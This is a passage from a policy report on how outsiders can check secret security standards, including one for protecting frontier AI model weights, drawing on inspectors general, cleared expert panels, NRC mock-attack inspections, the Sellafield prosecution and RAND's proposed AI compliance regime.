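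Whether the engineer could use this route depends on her employer's contracts. If the company sells services to an intelligence agency, she probably could. If it only has to follow the NSA's security standard, it may not count as a contractor, and an agreement with another part of the Pentagon might not help. The law also requires her concern to involve a serious problem with an intelligence activity, and it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Officials could again say that a company's locks are not an intelligence activity, or that complaining about a weak standard is a policy disagreement.

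A separate statute forbids intelligence agencies and their contractors from punishing employees for lawful disclosures to inspectors general and certain other officials. The president is responsible for enforcing it, which may not reassure an employee whose complaint would embarrass the administration. The statute does not protect people who give classified information to the press. A law that created an AI standard could explicitly entitle employees of every covered company to report weaknesses in the standard as well as violations of it.

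### Blocking an audit without saying so

Senator Duckworth says no Homeland Security secretary has ever used the formal power to stop an inspector general's audit. But in early 2026, the department's general counsel repeatedly reminded the inspector general's staff of that power and asked for a list of every active audit, inspection and criminal investigation. Duckworth called this an implied threat. A department spokeswoman replied that Congress had passed the law granting that power and could change it, according to Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026).

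She was right that the power is lawful. But Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, argued in *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats* that it is highly limited and that officials should not use it to intimidate.

Cuffari said the department was already obstructing him by other means. On 2 March he told Congress that the department had denied or delayed his access to several databases, including one that shows who holds a security clearance. He said it had also refused a routine step that would have given his investigators access to a classified intelligence programme, although the agency that ran the programme had approved. Noem denied blocking him and said he could have access to anything in the department.

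If Cuffari's account is accurate, the department got much of the benefit of the formal power to stop audits without using it. A secretary who uses that power has to give reasons, and Congress hears about it within weeks, but no such report is required when an official just doesn't grant a password. When Cuffari prepared to tell Congress about his access problems, the general counsel warned him that doing so could amount to "bad faith".

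### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The dismissals covered all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet departments, according to *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, an Associated Press story published by AM 920 The Answer. Those dismissed included Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office would help to oversee an NSA standard, but Cuffari kept his job.

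The president may remove an inspector general, but since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, according to Law & Crime. Trump did neither when he dismissed inspectors general, and eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that he had obviously violated the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. By then he had nominated replacements at five of the eight agencies, but the Senate had confirmed only one, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

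The administration's broader argument is that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, also gives him an unrestricted right to remove the officials who use that power. On this view, an investigator whom the president cannot easily dismiss is not accountable to anyone the voters elected. Even Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, filed a brief supporting the government in the case.

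Inspectors general can also behave badly. In 2024 a panel made up mostly of other inspectors general found that Cuffari had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, and it recommended discipline that could include removal. President Biden took no action. A president needs some way to remove an unfit inspector general, but the law that Trump broke already allowed removal with 30 days' notice and a stated reason.

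Critics worry about the inspectors general who remain, because someone who can lose their job by email has a reason to avoid embarrassing the White House. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, says Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined. Such caution is especially hard to detect in classified work, because outsiders cannot compare the published summary with the full report. Still, Cuffari publicly accused a department in Trump's administration of obstruction a year after the dismissals, so fear of removal has not silenced every inspector general.

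The Supreme Court strengthened the president's position on 29 June 2026, when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it gave the president "far greater power than ever before", according to Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Officially Kills Precedent that Protected Agencies from a Vengeful President*.

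The ruling does not settle whether Congress can restrict the removal of inspectors general. The government can argue that if Congress cannot protect a commissioner from dismissal, it cannot delay an inspector general's dismissal either. The inspectors general can reply that a notice rule only makes the president wait and explain himself. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that in October another judge rejected the administration's theory in the case of a dismissed federal prosecutor, finding that Congress may regulate the removal of lower-ranking officers. It isn't clear that the same reasoning would protect someone whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

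Judge Reyes paused the case brought by the inspectors general to wait for the Supreme Court, then told both sides in July 2026 to prepare for a final round of arguments. She has already refused to reinstate the eight, so the most they are likely to win is back pay and a declaration that their dismissals were unlawful.

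## Can a cleared outside panel judge whether a secret standard is strong enough?

Auditors showed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had scaled back the attack it assumed plants would face after the industry complained, and an inspector general's testers showed that airport screeners missed hidden weapons. Judging whether a standard would stop a future attack is harder, because it takes a technical prediction that most auditors lack the training to make.

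Suppose a secret standard limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold a company's model weights. The weights take up one terabyte and the limit is ten kilobytes a second, so copying them out would take a little over three years. An auditor could check the arithmetic and confirm that every company had installed the limit. An engineer would ask whether a thief could compress the weights first. If they shrank to a quarter of their size and the model still worked well, the theft would take less than ten months. Someone who had worked in state hacking might know that an intelligence service would be willing to wait that long.

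A cleared outside panel puts people like these in a room with the standard and the evidence behind it.

### Setting up the panel

How well a panel can judge a secret standard depends heavily on who appoints its members. An agency that appoints its own reviewers can choose lenient ones, so Congress may prefer to have another body appoint them, such as the National Academies, a private non-profit that has advised the government on science since 1863.

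The executive branch still decides who gets a clearance, and it can withdraw one. In March 2025 President Trump ordered several people stripped of theirs, including Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer. A judge restored Zaid's clearance in December, and the government appealed. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that the appeal judges spent much of the hearing on whether courts may review such a decision at all. If they may not, a president could stop a panel member from seeing the secret standard by revoking their clearance, even without the power to dismiss them.

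Cleared members also need access to particular documents. A law could entitle them to the standard, its earlier drafts, the threat intelligence and the inspection results, so that the agency doesn't choose what they read.

The terms of reference, which set out the questions the panel has to answer, matter just as much. If the NSA asks how it might improve a standard, the panel can make many good suggestions without ever saying that the standard is too weak. Some questions are also unsuitable for a technical panel. The National Academies added a sentence to the terms of a study that Congress ordered after the Fukushima nuclear accident, ruling out policy recommendations that involve non-technical value judgements. The introduction to the Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016) gives cost and public acceptability as examples of non-technical factors. Elected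 officials have to decide how much failure is acceptable, though experts can estimate how often a standard would fail.

Finally, the panel needs an enforceable right to publish. Federal law gave the government until 13 September 2026 to release or summarise a ruling by the secret court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. The government had released nothing by 27 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, and two senators were demanding the names of the officials responsible.

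### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that federal agencies set up or use for collective advice. The agency must file a charter stating the committee's purpose, balance the points of view among its members, announce meetings in advance, keep minutes and let the public attend. It may close a meeting to discuss classified information, so a panel on a secret standard could comply with the Act. The public would not hear the discussion but would know that the panel existed, who was on it and when it met.

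The House bill for an NSA AI Security Playbook contains an exemption that would remove those protections. The NSA's director would interview experts, host roundtables and expert panels, visit AI facilities and review the developers' own safety policies, but none of this would count as setting up or using an advisory committee. The director would decide which developers and researchers to consult. If he heard only from the largest companies, the bill would not require him to invite anyone else or to tell the public who took part.

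The exemption is reasonable while the NSA is gathering facts. The director would owe Congress a first report within 90 days, and chartering a balanced committee could use up most of that time. Companies might also describe their weaknesses more frankly without a public record of the meeting. The exemption makes much less sense for a panel that is supposed to reassure the public, because people would want to know who had judged the standard.

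The bill also requires the director to work with a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that does long-term research for the government under contract. The centre must already have studied how to protect AI models from hostile states. RAND fits that description, and its researchers devised the SL1 to SL5 security levels. It would bring a lot of expertise, but if it helped to write the strategies, it could not later judge them independently.

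The Act has separate rules for the National Academies, which must name their committee members and let the public comment on them. An Academies committee has already examined nuclear security in closed meetings.

### Nuclear fuel in pools

Used nuclear fuel stays hot and radioactive for years, and power plants first store it in pools of water. After September 2001, some analysts argued that plants had packed the pools too densely, and that if an attack drained one, the fuel could overheat and its zirconium casing could catch fire. Others publicly disagreed, and in late 2003 Congress asked the National Academies to investigate. According to the Academies' *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), legislators wanted a classified report within six months and an unclassified public summary.

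The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for the study, although the panel would examine matters the Commission regulated. The National Academies chose the members, who included a retired Commission official, a retired engineer from General Electric's nuclear business and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The panel's expertise covered heat transfer, ballistics, structural engineering and terrorism. Its members visited four American power plants and storage sites in Germany, and 15 outside reviewers commented on the draft.

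The panel finished its classified report in July 2004. Its main conclusions appear in the National Academies' *Summary for Congress*:

- Terrorists could succeed in attacking a fuel pool, although it would be difficult.
- If the attack started a fire that spread through the fuel, it could release large amounts of radioactive material.
- Plants could probably make such a fire less likely by rearranging the fuel and providing water sprays that would work even after severe damage to the building.
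- Dry casks, which are sealed containers that need no water, are inherently more secure than pools, but only older fuel can go in them.
- Terrorists would find it difficult to steal enough fuel for a significant "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material.

The panel thought all plants could probably rearrange their fuel quickly and cheaply, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It had not examined individual plants and did not know which pools were most at risk, so it asked the Commission to find out.

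These conclusions at least partly answered the question that had divided the analysts. The worst case was physically possible, and there was a cheap way to reduce the danger. GAO's auditors could not have worked this out from the Commission's files.

### Nine months to publish

The public version did not come out until 6 April 2005. The Commission had told the Academies that the drafts it saw were unfit for public release. The Office of Congresswoman Nita Lowey (2005), a New York Democrat, blamed the Commission's objections for the delay. The Commission's chairman, Nils Diaz, said he and his colleagues had repeatedly offered to meet the panel and resolve the problem.

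The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) published its criticisms of the panel's report three weeks before the public could read the report. Writing to Congress on 14 March, the Commission called some of the panel's attack scenarios unreasonable and rejected some of the panel's advice for lacking "a sound technical basis". As an example, it cited a finding that moving fuel into dry casks earlier would be prudent. The public version of the panel's report made a milder claim, that the Commission "may conclude" after studying each plant that earlier moves would be prudent at some of them. The study's director called the Commission's account incomplete and "less-than-accurate". Readers could compare that account with the panel's report only because Congress had insisted on a public version.

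Louis Lanzerotti, the physicist who chaired the panel, said the public report contained every finding and recommendation in the classified one, without the protected details. If so, the dispute delayed the public report by nine months but did not remove any of the panel's conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the Commission's objections were necessary, because they have not seen the drafts.

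The panel also warned that secrecy was keeping valuable information from the plants' operators, and it recommended that the Commission share more with them and with the companies that sell storage systems. An AI standard could have the same problem. If the NSA will not tell a company's engineers how foreign spies break in, the engineers may spend their time on the wrong defences.

The panel, too, evidently lacked some of the information it wanted when it wrote its classified report. In January 2005, six months after finishing the report, its members asked the Commission for more secret information about security measures the Commission had already ordered. The Commission supplied it so that the members could decide whether to revise the report.

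### What the Commission did with the advice

The Commission accepted some recommendations and resisted others. After Fukushima, Congress asked a second Academies committee to revisit the subject. The National Academies' *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Is ‘Wake-Up Call’ for U.S.* (2016) reports that the committee found the Commission had carried out most of the earlier recommendations, with two exceptions.

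| The panel's recommendation | The Commission's reply in March 2005 | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Act promptly to limit the damage if a pool loses its water | Agreed, and told plants to make any further changes by 31 August 2005 | Not among the exceptions |
| Review protection of loose fuel rods against theft by knowledgeable insiders | Said such a theft was not credible, because of the radiation and the detectors around the pool | Not among the exceptions |
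| Analyse specific attacks on pools, such as with large aircraft or explosives | Agreed to some analysis, but called the full range more than it needed | Not done |
| Have an independent organisation assess the security measures | Agreed that this was desirable, and pointed to its inspector general, its advisory committees and GAO | Not done |

The panel deserves only part of the credit for the improvements. In February 2002, before the study began, the Commission had ordered plants to prepare for damaged cooling systems, and it described its later work on the pools as independent of the panel. But it was slowest to act on the recommendations that would have tested its own judgement about attackers. By 2016 it had also analysed whether plants should move fuel into dry casks sooner, but the Academies found the analysis of limited use for judging the risks of storage, partly because it left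 out sabotage.

An outside panel can give a good technical answer but may be unable to make the regulator act on it. Congress asked the Commission to take the recommendations seriously but did not require it to adopt them. Still, because the list of recommendations was public, the second committee was able to use it 12 years later to identify what was missing.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

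The Academies' panel disbanded after its study, but a permanent body can review the same programme year after year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, created in 2004, checks whether the government follows its own safeguards when it spies. The president appoints its members and the Senate confirms them. The board assesses privacy rather than the strength of defences, but its recent history shows the risk to any panel whose members the president can dismiss.

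In 2023 the full board reported on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search those messages. The board put the most sensitive material in a classified annex and published the rest. Three members wanted the government to get a court's permission before reading the results of a search for an American's communications. The other members objected that this would "strangle the government's ability" to stop hostile actors in the United States. The board attached their statement to the report, and Just Security's *The PCLOB Stubs Its Toe on Use of U.S. Person Queries* sided with them.

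Readers could see that people with the same access had disagreed, and why. A panel reviewing an AI security standard could similarly publish how many members thought the standard would stop a foreign intelligence service, along with a short statement from those who didn't.

On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed members of the board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. According to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, President Trump removed all three Democrats and left one Republican, Beth Williams. The board no longer had a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act formally.

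The board nevertheless released a staff report on Section 702 in the spring of 2026, shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewing the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, welcomed it. The FBI had cut its searches for Americans from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and followed the rules in 98.5 percent of them. The board's staff had also questioned whether the agencies were vetting foreign visitors as Congress wanted, so the report was not simply praise.

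Senator Ron Wyden read the report differently. In a 2026 press release, he said that the FBI had refused to explain why its "sensitive" searches, which cover journalists and political and religious groups, had more than tripled. He also said that the report left out a secret legal interpretation that the board had discussed in its 2023 classified annex. Unlike an ordinary reader, Wyden could notice the omission because he sits on the Senate intelligence committee.

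The staff may have had good reasons to leave it out, and their figures may be right. But in 2023 a board member who thought the majority had missed something could say so in the report, while by 2026 nobody was left on the board to disagree with Williams.

### The lawsuit over the removals

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, sued in February 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they alleged that he had dismissed them to deny the board a quorum and to stop Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. In May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Congress had meant to protect the members from removal at will, and ordered the board to take them back.

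An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's removal power, and that the board's statute contains none. The judges would not infer a limit, because the board analyses and advises but does not decide cases as a court does. LeBlanc and Felten warned that the board could not perform its legal duties without a quorum. The judges noted that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had let those removals stand while the cases continued.

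The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the president won in June 2026. In November the members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The judges have apparently not ruled yet.

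A law creating an AI panel could specify when the president may remove a member, but courts might strike down that clause under *Slaughter*. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*, the Court objected to removal protections at agencies that have significant executive power. A panel that only gives advice arguably has very little. Congress could also avoid the issue by having the Academies choose the panel, since the president does not appoint their committee members, though he might still be able to withdraw their clearances.

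### Permanent committees and hired advisers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a permanent technical panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Congress established it by law in 1957, so the Commission cannot abolish it after an unwelcome report. The Commission says the members come from universities and related industries and typically have decades of experience. The Commission chooses them, which limits their independence, but the committee publishes its reports on reactor applications except for the protected parts. A permanent committee can also remember what the agency promised previously. But this committee mainly studies accidents, so it only partly met the Academies' request for an independent check on security.

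JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the Defense Department and other agencies since about 1960. Many of its members hold clearances. An agency commissions each study, sets the question and usually decides who else may read the report.

JASON could be very useful to the NSA, which might accept blunt criticism of a draft standard if nobody else would see it. It would do much less for the public, because an agency that controls publication can release a favourable study and shelve an unfavourable one. Even a very favourable public report would therefore be weak evidence that the standard was adequate.

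### The shortage of independent AI experts

A panel judging an AI security standard would need people who know how frontier developers store and run their models, and people who know how states break into computers. Few people know both, and those who understand the developers' systems best usually work for the developers. Intelligence agencies hold much of the knowledge about state hacking. If the NSA wrote the standard, any of its former hackers on the panel would be judging their old colleagues' work.

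The paper *AI Security Priorities* gives an idea of how small the field is. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells to AI developers, and two of those three co-founded the firm and own shares in it. Four more work for RAND, and another left RAND for a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Another author is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A government that wanted a panel with no ties to the industry or to RAND's security levels would have to rule out most of these people.

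Clearances shrink the pool of candidates further, because normally only American citizens can hold one and many leading AI researchers are foreign. Gekker and colleagues want the government to adapt its vetting of personnel for access to sensitive AI capabilities. That could produce more candidates for a panel, although most might still be company employees. The experts they consulted also ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important priorities. A panel could use such protocols to compare companies.

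RAND dealt with the authors' conflicts of interest by disclosing them and appointing peer reviewers who had no financial stake in the recommendations. After the reviewers read the disclosure, RAND asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with something to gain, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. A government could do the same for a secret panel, as long as it also gave the reviewers security clearances. It could let a company's engineer explain how the systems work but leave the final judgement to people without a stake.

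Another way to ease the shortage is to combine specialists, as the panel on spent fuel did, instead of looking for people who know everything. The panel's ballistics expert did not have to understand how fuel burns. The panel also included retired people, who had the knowledge but no longer had an employer. Using retired people would work less well for AI, because someone who left a frontier developer two years ago may be describing computers that the company no longer uses.

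### The risk of leaks

Security officials can rightly object that every additional reader might leak the standard, carelessly or for money, but the added risk depends on how many people can already read it. Suppose that 1,000 company engineers must see the standard to follow it, and that each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Adding 30 panel members and staff with the same odds raises it to about 64 percent.

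These numbers are invented, and they understate one danger. An engineer knows how one company protects itself, but a panel member might know every company's weaknesses and the intelligence about who is attacking them, so a foreign spy would rather recruit the panel member. The government could reduce the harm by making members read the documents in its own secure rooms, and by showing them what the intelligence agencies have concluded but not how the agencies got their information.

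Restricting access can also keep findings from the people who have to act on them, as when Homeland Security withheld the finding about airport scanners from TSA leaders.

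## How can outsiders know that a secret standard is enforced?

A panel can judge a standard in a few months, but someone has to enforce it for as long as the rules last. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this at American nuclear plants, where its inspectors check security throughout the year and stage mock attacks. Congress requires the agency to report the results to two committees every year, in a public version and, if needed, a classified one. The agency sent the latest report on 16 June (NRC, 2026).

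The public part of NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 gives totals and explains how inspectors rate what they find. NRC withholds a second part, marked "Official Use Only", which describes each finding.

### How a mock attack works

The most demanding inspection is the force-on-force exercise, which NRC runs at each site every three years. Inspectors first walk the site, count the defenders and look at their positions. They also play out attacks on a model of the plant and discuss what the local police would do. Serving members of US Special Operations Command, which leads the military's elite units, then help the inspectors write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses.

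A mock attack force carries out those scenarios, using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire and explosives. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty in case of a real attack and fields a second team for the exercise. At a power plant, the attackers try to destroy a complete "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the fuel pool. NRC then gives the exercise one of four scores:

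- Effective: the guards carried out the plant's protective strategy as its approved plans require.
- Marginal: the guards saved the complete target set, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it first.
- Ineffective: the plant did not show that it could carry out its strategy.
- Indeterminate: something skewed the exercise so badly that NRC could not determine the outcome, such as a serious mistake by the people controlling it.

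An effective exercise is good evidence that the guards are trained and that the plan works against the assumed attack, but not that the assumed attack is severe enough, because the mock attackers are modelled on it. When the commissioners removed two weapons from the design basis threat, as GAO described in its 2006 review, guards did not have to defeat those weapons in an exercise.

### What the 2025 totals reveal

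| Public figure for 2025 | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 33 mock attacks completed, three cancelled | NRC was still testing guards in practice | How many attackers there were, or how they were armed |
| 30 effective, one marginal, two ineffective | Guards usually did well, but the test was hard enough for some to fail | Which sites failed, and how |
| 162 inspections, 64 findings | Inspectors visited often and recorded faults | How many faults they missed |
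| 41 of the 61 findings at power plants concerned cybersecurity | Plants broke these rules far more often than any others | Whether a hacker could have used any of the faults |
| Two violations above the lowest severity level | Each had, or could have had, at least moderate consequences | What happened |

At power plants, the NRC uses severity levels for violations that its ordinary ratings do not fully cover, such as deliberate misconduct or interference with its oversight. The two violations in the last row may therefore have been fairly serious, but a reader can't conclude more than that.

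The number of findings fell by 48 percent from 2024, while the number of inspections fell by only 10 percent, so findings per inspection dropped from nearly 0.7 to about 0.4. NRC attributes the fall partly to large reductions in faults involving cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and partly to a change in its own inspections. Since June 2025, its inspectors have checked only the minimum number of items their procedures require, unless a plant performs badly. A funding lapse also stopped routine inspections for six weeks that autumn. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better security and how much from inspectors checking less.

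The cybersecurity figure may also depend on who did the inspecting. *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program*, by the agency's own inspector general, found that the guidance for these inspections was unclear, so two inspectors could reasonably disagree about what to record.

The totals are also more informative about the industry than about any one plant. If a plant's guards would lose one in five attacks of the assumed kind, they would still win both of two NRC exercises 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and nobody would test them that way again for three years.

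NRC scored eight exercises as ineffective between 2018 and 2025. It rated every resulting finding Green, which means "very low" significance and requires no further action once the plant has corrected the fault. People living near those plants might reasonably ask how badly an exercise must go to receive a more serious rating. The Green ratings may be justified, since NRC says that plants put temporary protection in place when an exercise reveals a significant weakness, and some of the failures may have had narrow causes. But the public can't read the explanation for any of the ratings.

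### The sleeping guard

NRC's ratings had misled the public before. *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (GAO, 2003) examined how NRC inspectors classified the security problems they found. In 2000 and 2001, the inspectors recorded 72 "non-cited violations" and no cited ones.

The difference mattered because a plant did not have to reply in writing to a non-cited violation, and inspectors did not routinely check that it had fixed the problem. They could use the category if the problem had not come up more than twice in the past year, or if it had caused no direct and immediate harm. GAO gave several examples:

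- An inspector found a guard who had slept on duty for more than half an hour. The violation was non-cited partly because nobody had attacked the plant while he slept.
- A security officer falsified logs to show that he had checked doors in a vital area when he was somewhere else. He was the area's only protection at the time.
- Guards let several people into a plant without physically searching them, although two detectors had found metal in their clothing.

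The NRC published a security rating for each plant on its website. It rated the plant with the sleeping guard as "meeting security objectives" for that period, and gave the same rating to the plant that had skipped the searches. The inspectors had followed their guidance and the website accurately reported the result, but the rating would still have misled readers, and only someone with access to the inspection reports could have corrected them.

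NRC (2003) complained to Representative Edward Markey, one of the two members who had requested the review, that GAO had mischaracterised its inspections and misrepresented the high level of security at plants. NRC had also told GAO that the problems were relatively minor. GAO had not assessed security at individual plants, so it could not show that any of them was unsafe. But it made the narrower criticism that NRC did not know whether plants had fixed these problems, and that criticism did not depend on how secure the plants were.

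A year later, Wells (2004), in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, told a House subcommittee that NRC was still not following up to verify that plants had corrected every violation. NRC was also approving new security plans based largely on a paper review. GAO's staff read 12 of the 65 sites' draft plans and found that they relied almost entirely on an industry template. The plans put the guards' defensive positions "where necessary" and did not specify the guards' weapons. An inspector could hardly catch a plant violating such a vague plan, although the plans did refer to more detailed documents.

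### Preparing for the test

The auditors also read the reports on 80 force-on-force inspections from 1991 to 2001. The NRC gave plants up to a year's notice, and many used the time to train their guards, hire more of them or build extra barriers.

| Defences during the exercises | Inspections | Guards lost at least one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beforehand | 45 | 10 (22 percent) |
| As the security plan required | 35 | 19 (54 percent) |

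Guards failed in 36 percent of all inspections, but they failed more than half the time at plants that defended themselves as they had promised to. Anyone who saw only the combined result would have missed this difference. The comparison is rough. An NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 inspections had used more guards than the plan required, by 80 percent on average, and that the reports had not recorded all of the increases.

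Plants that added guards for an exercise could remove them afterwards, because NRC could hold plants only to their security plans, which did not include the extra guards. NRC stopped allowing extra guards and barriers in November 2000, less than a year before it suspended the exercises. The Energy Department let its own nuclear sites make improvements before an exercise, but it made them add the improvements to their plans and sent inspectors back to check that they were still there.

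The attackers were sometimes unsuitable too. The terrorists were played by off-duty guards and plant managers, some of whom had an interest in losing. They often had rubber guns and little or no training in how to attack. NRC then agreed to use trained attackers, but it let the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute choose the company supplying them. According to Wells, that company also provided the guards at about half of the sites to be tested. Its guards at an Energy Department site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had recently been suspected of cheating by studying the attack plans in advance and disabling the laser sensors that recorded when they had been "shot".

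The value of a public pass rate depends on the test conditions. The NRC could safely publish many of these conditions, including who employs the mock attackers, how much notice the plant gets and whether it may add guards.

### Plants take over the exercises

From the end of 2028, the NRC plans to stop running force-on-force exercises at power plants and instead observe one that each plant runs for itself. The commissioners' April 2026 decision went further than their staff had proposed. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the staff had recommended two exercises per inspection and a larger role for the plant in writing the scenarios.

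In *Staff Requirements*, the Commission's secretary, Safford (2026), relayed the decision that the staff must plan for a future in which NRC no longer provides the mock attackers or the laser equipment, and must send the commissioners a plan by June 2028. In the meantime, the commissioners want one exercise per inspection, which they called "current practice", although the public report counts two per inspection in 2025. With one exercise, the plant whose guards lose one attack in five would pass 80 percent of the time.

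The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the wider overhaul of security inspections, which is meant to achieve the same goals with about half the resources. The agency says that plants will contribute more to the scenarios but that it will keep the power to review and approve them. The commissioners also told staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines significantly.

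Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he called them "stage-managed" and said they would create unacceptable conflicts of interest. The group has campaigned on this for decades. It points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the first 57 plants tested had failed by 1998, and that the industry responded by pressing the NRC to end the programme.

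Inspectors will watch the exercises and can object to an easy scenario, so comparing them to wrestling may be too harsh. But GAO's findings from the 1990s are a good reason to worry about mock attackers who work for the plant. Outsiders may also find it harder to tell whether standards slip. The commissioners approved a new way of describing the outcomes, meant to focus on learning from weaknesses and correcting them. If NRC drops the word "ineffective", outsiders will not be able to compare the results for 2029 with the two failures in 2025.

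### Sellafield in court

A regulator can also show that it enforces a confidential plan by prosecuting a company for breaking it. Sellafield, in north-west England, holds the world's largest stockpile of plutonium. Its operator, Sellafield Ltd, belongs to a British government body and has a security plan that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approved. In June 2024 the company pleaded guilty to three offences, which ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) sets out:

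- It failed to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately on its computer network.
- It failed to arrange yearly checks by an authorised tester on its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.
- It failed to arrange the same yearly checks on its ordinary information technology.

The hearing that August disclosed a surprising amount of detail. According to IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), which reprints a Financial Times story, prosecutors told the court that ONR had raised problems with the company for a "number of years". Independent testers had found weaknesses in late 2022 that could have let hackers into the network. A subcontractor had also emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", without setting off an alarm. The company replied that most of the documents were his personal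 files and that it had lost no sensitive information.

The company's lawyer said that a hacker who took over the systems could not have caused a catastrophe. The Record's *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* reported that he also denied claims that someone had already hacked the site. ONR agreed that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. But one of its inspectors had noted in 2023 that the site might need up to 18 months to recover fully from a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment.

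In October 2024 the judge fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. The law allowed an unlimited fine, and the company had paid more, £400,000, for a health and safety breach the year before. Because the state owns the company, a public body paid the fine, and the punishment was mostly the publicity.

The published accounts of the case leave out the technical details of the weaknesses and most of what the security plan required. The prosecutors did not need this information for two of the three charges, which concerned a yearly check that the company had not arranged. A court can hear evidence of a missed check without learning how to break into the network. The company also pleaded guilty. If it had fought the charges, ONR might have had to prove in detail at trial that the protection was inadequate, which could have been harder.

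The public learned all this late. The failings dated from 2019 to 2023, and by the time of the fine ONR was already praising the company's new leadership. The prosecution was the first under rules dating from 2003, which could mean that most operators obeyed their plans for two decades or that ONR preferred to settle problems privately. The court did not have to decide whether the plan itself was strong enough.

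### RAND's model for AI companies

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied how seven American compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, get companies to follow security rules. The RAND researchers concluded that a regime needs four elements:

- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning a body with the authority, money and expertise to run it;
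- security requirements that companies can be held to;
- verification, such as audits and compulsory reports;
- enforcement, such as penalties or the loss of a benefit.

They found that a regime with one weak element gets less compliance. The NRC in 2003 is a good example. It had legal authority, an approved security plan for every plant and the power to shut a plant down, but it often did not verify that plants had fixed the problems its inspectors found.

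The researchers then sketched several regimes for AI. In the strictest, Congress would pass a law requiring the developers of high-risk models to protect them against theft and misuse, including by foreign states. A new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department would enforce it, in roughly these steps:

1. The developer registers its model and assesses its own security.
2. The institute places the model in a tier according to its risk.
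3. The developer submits a security plan.
4. The institute reviews the plan, inspects the company and decides whether to approve it.
5. Audits continue, and the company reports incidents as they happen and its risks every quarter.

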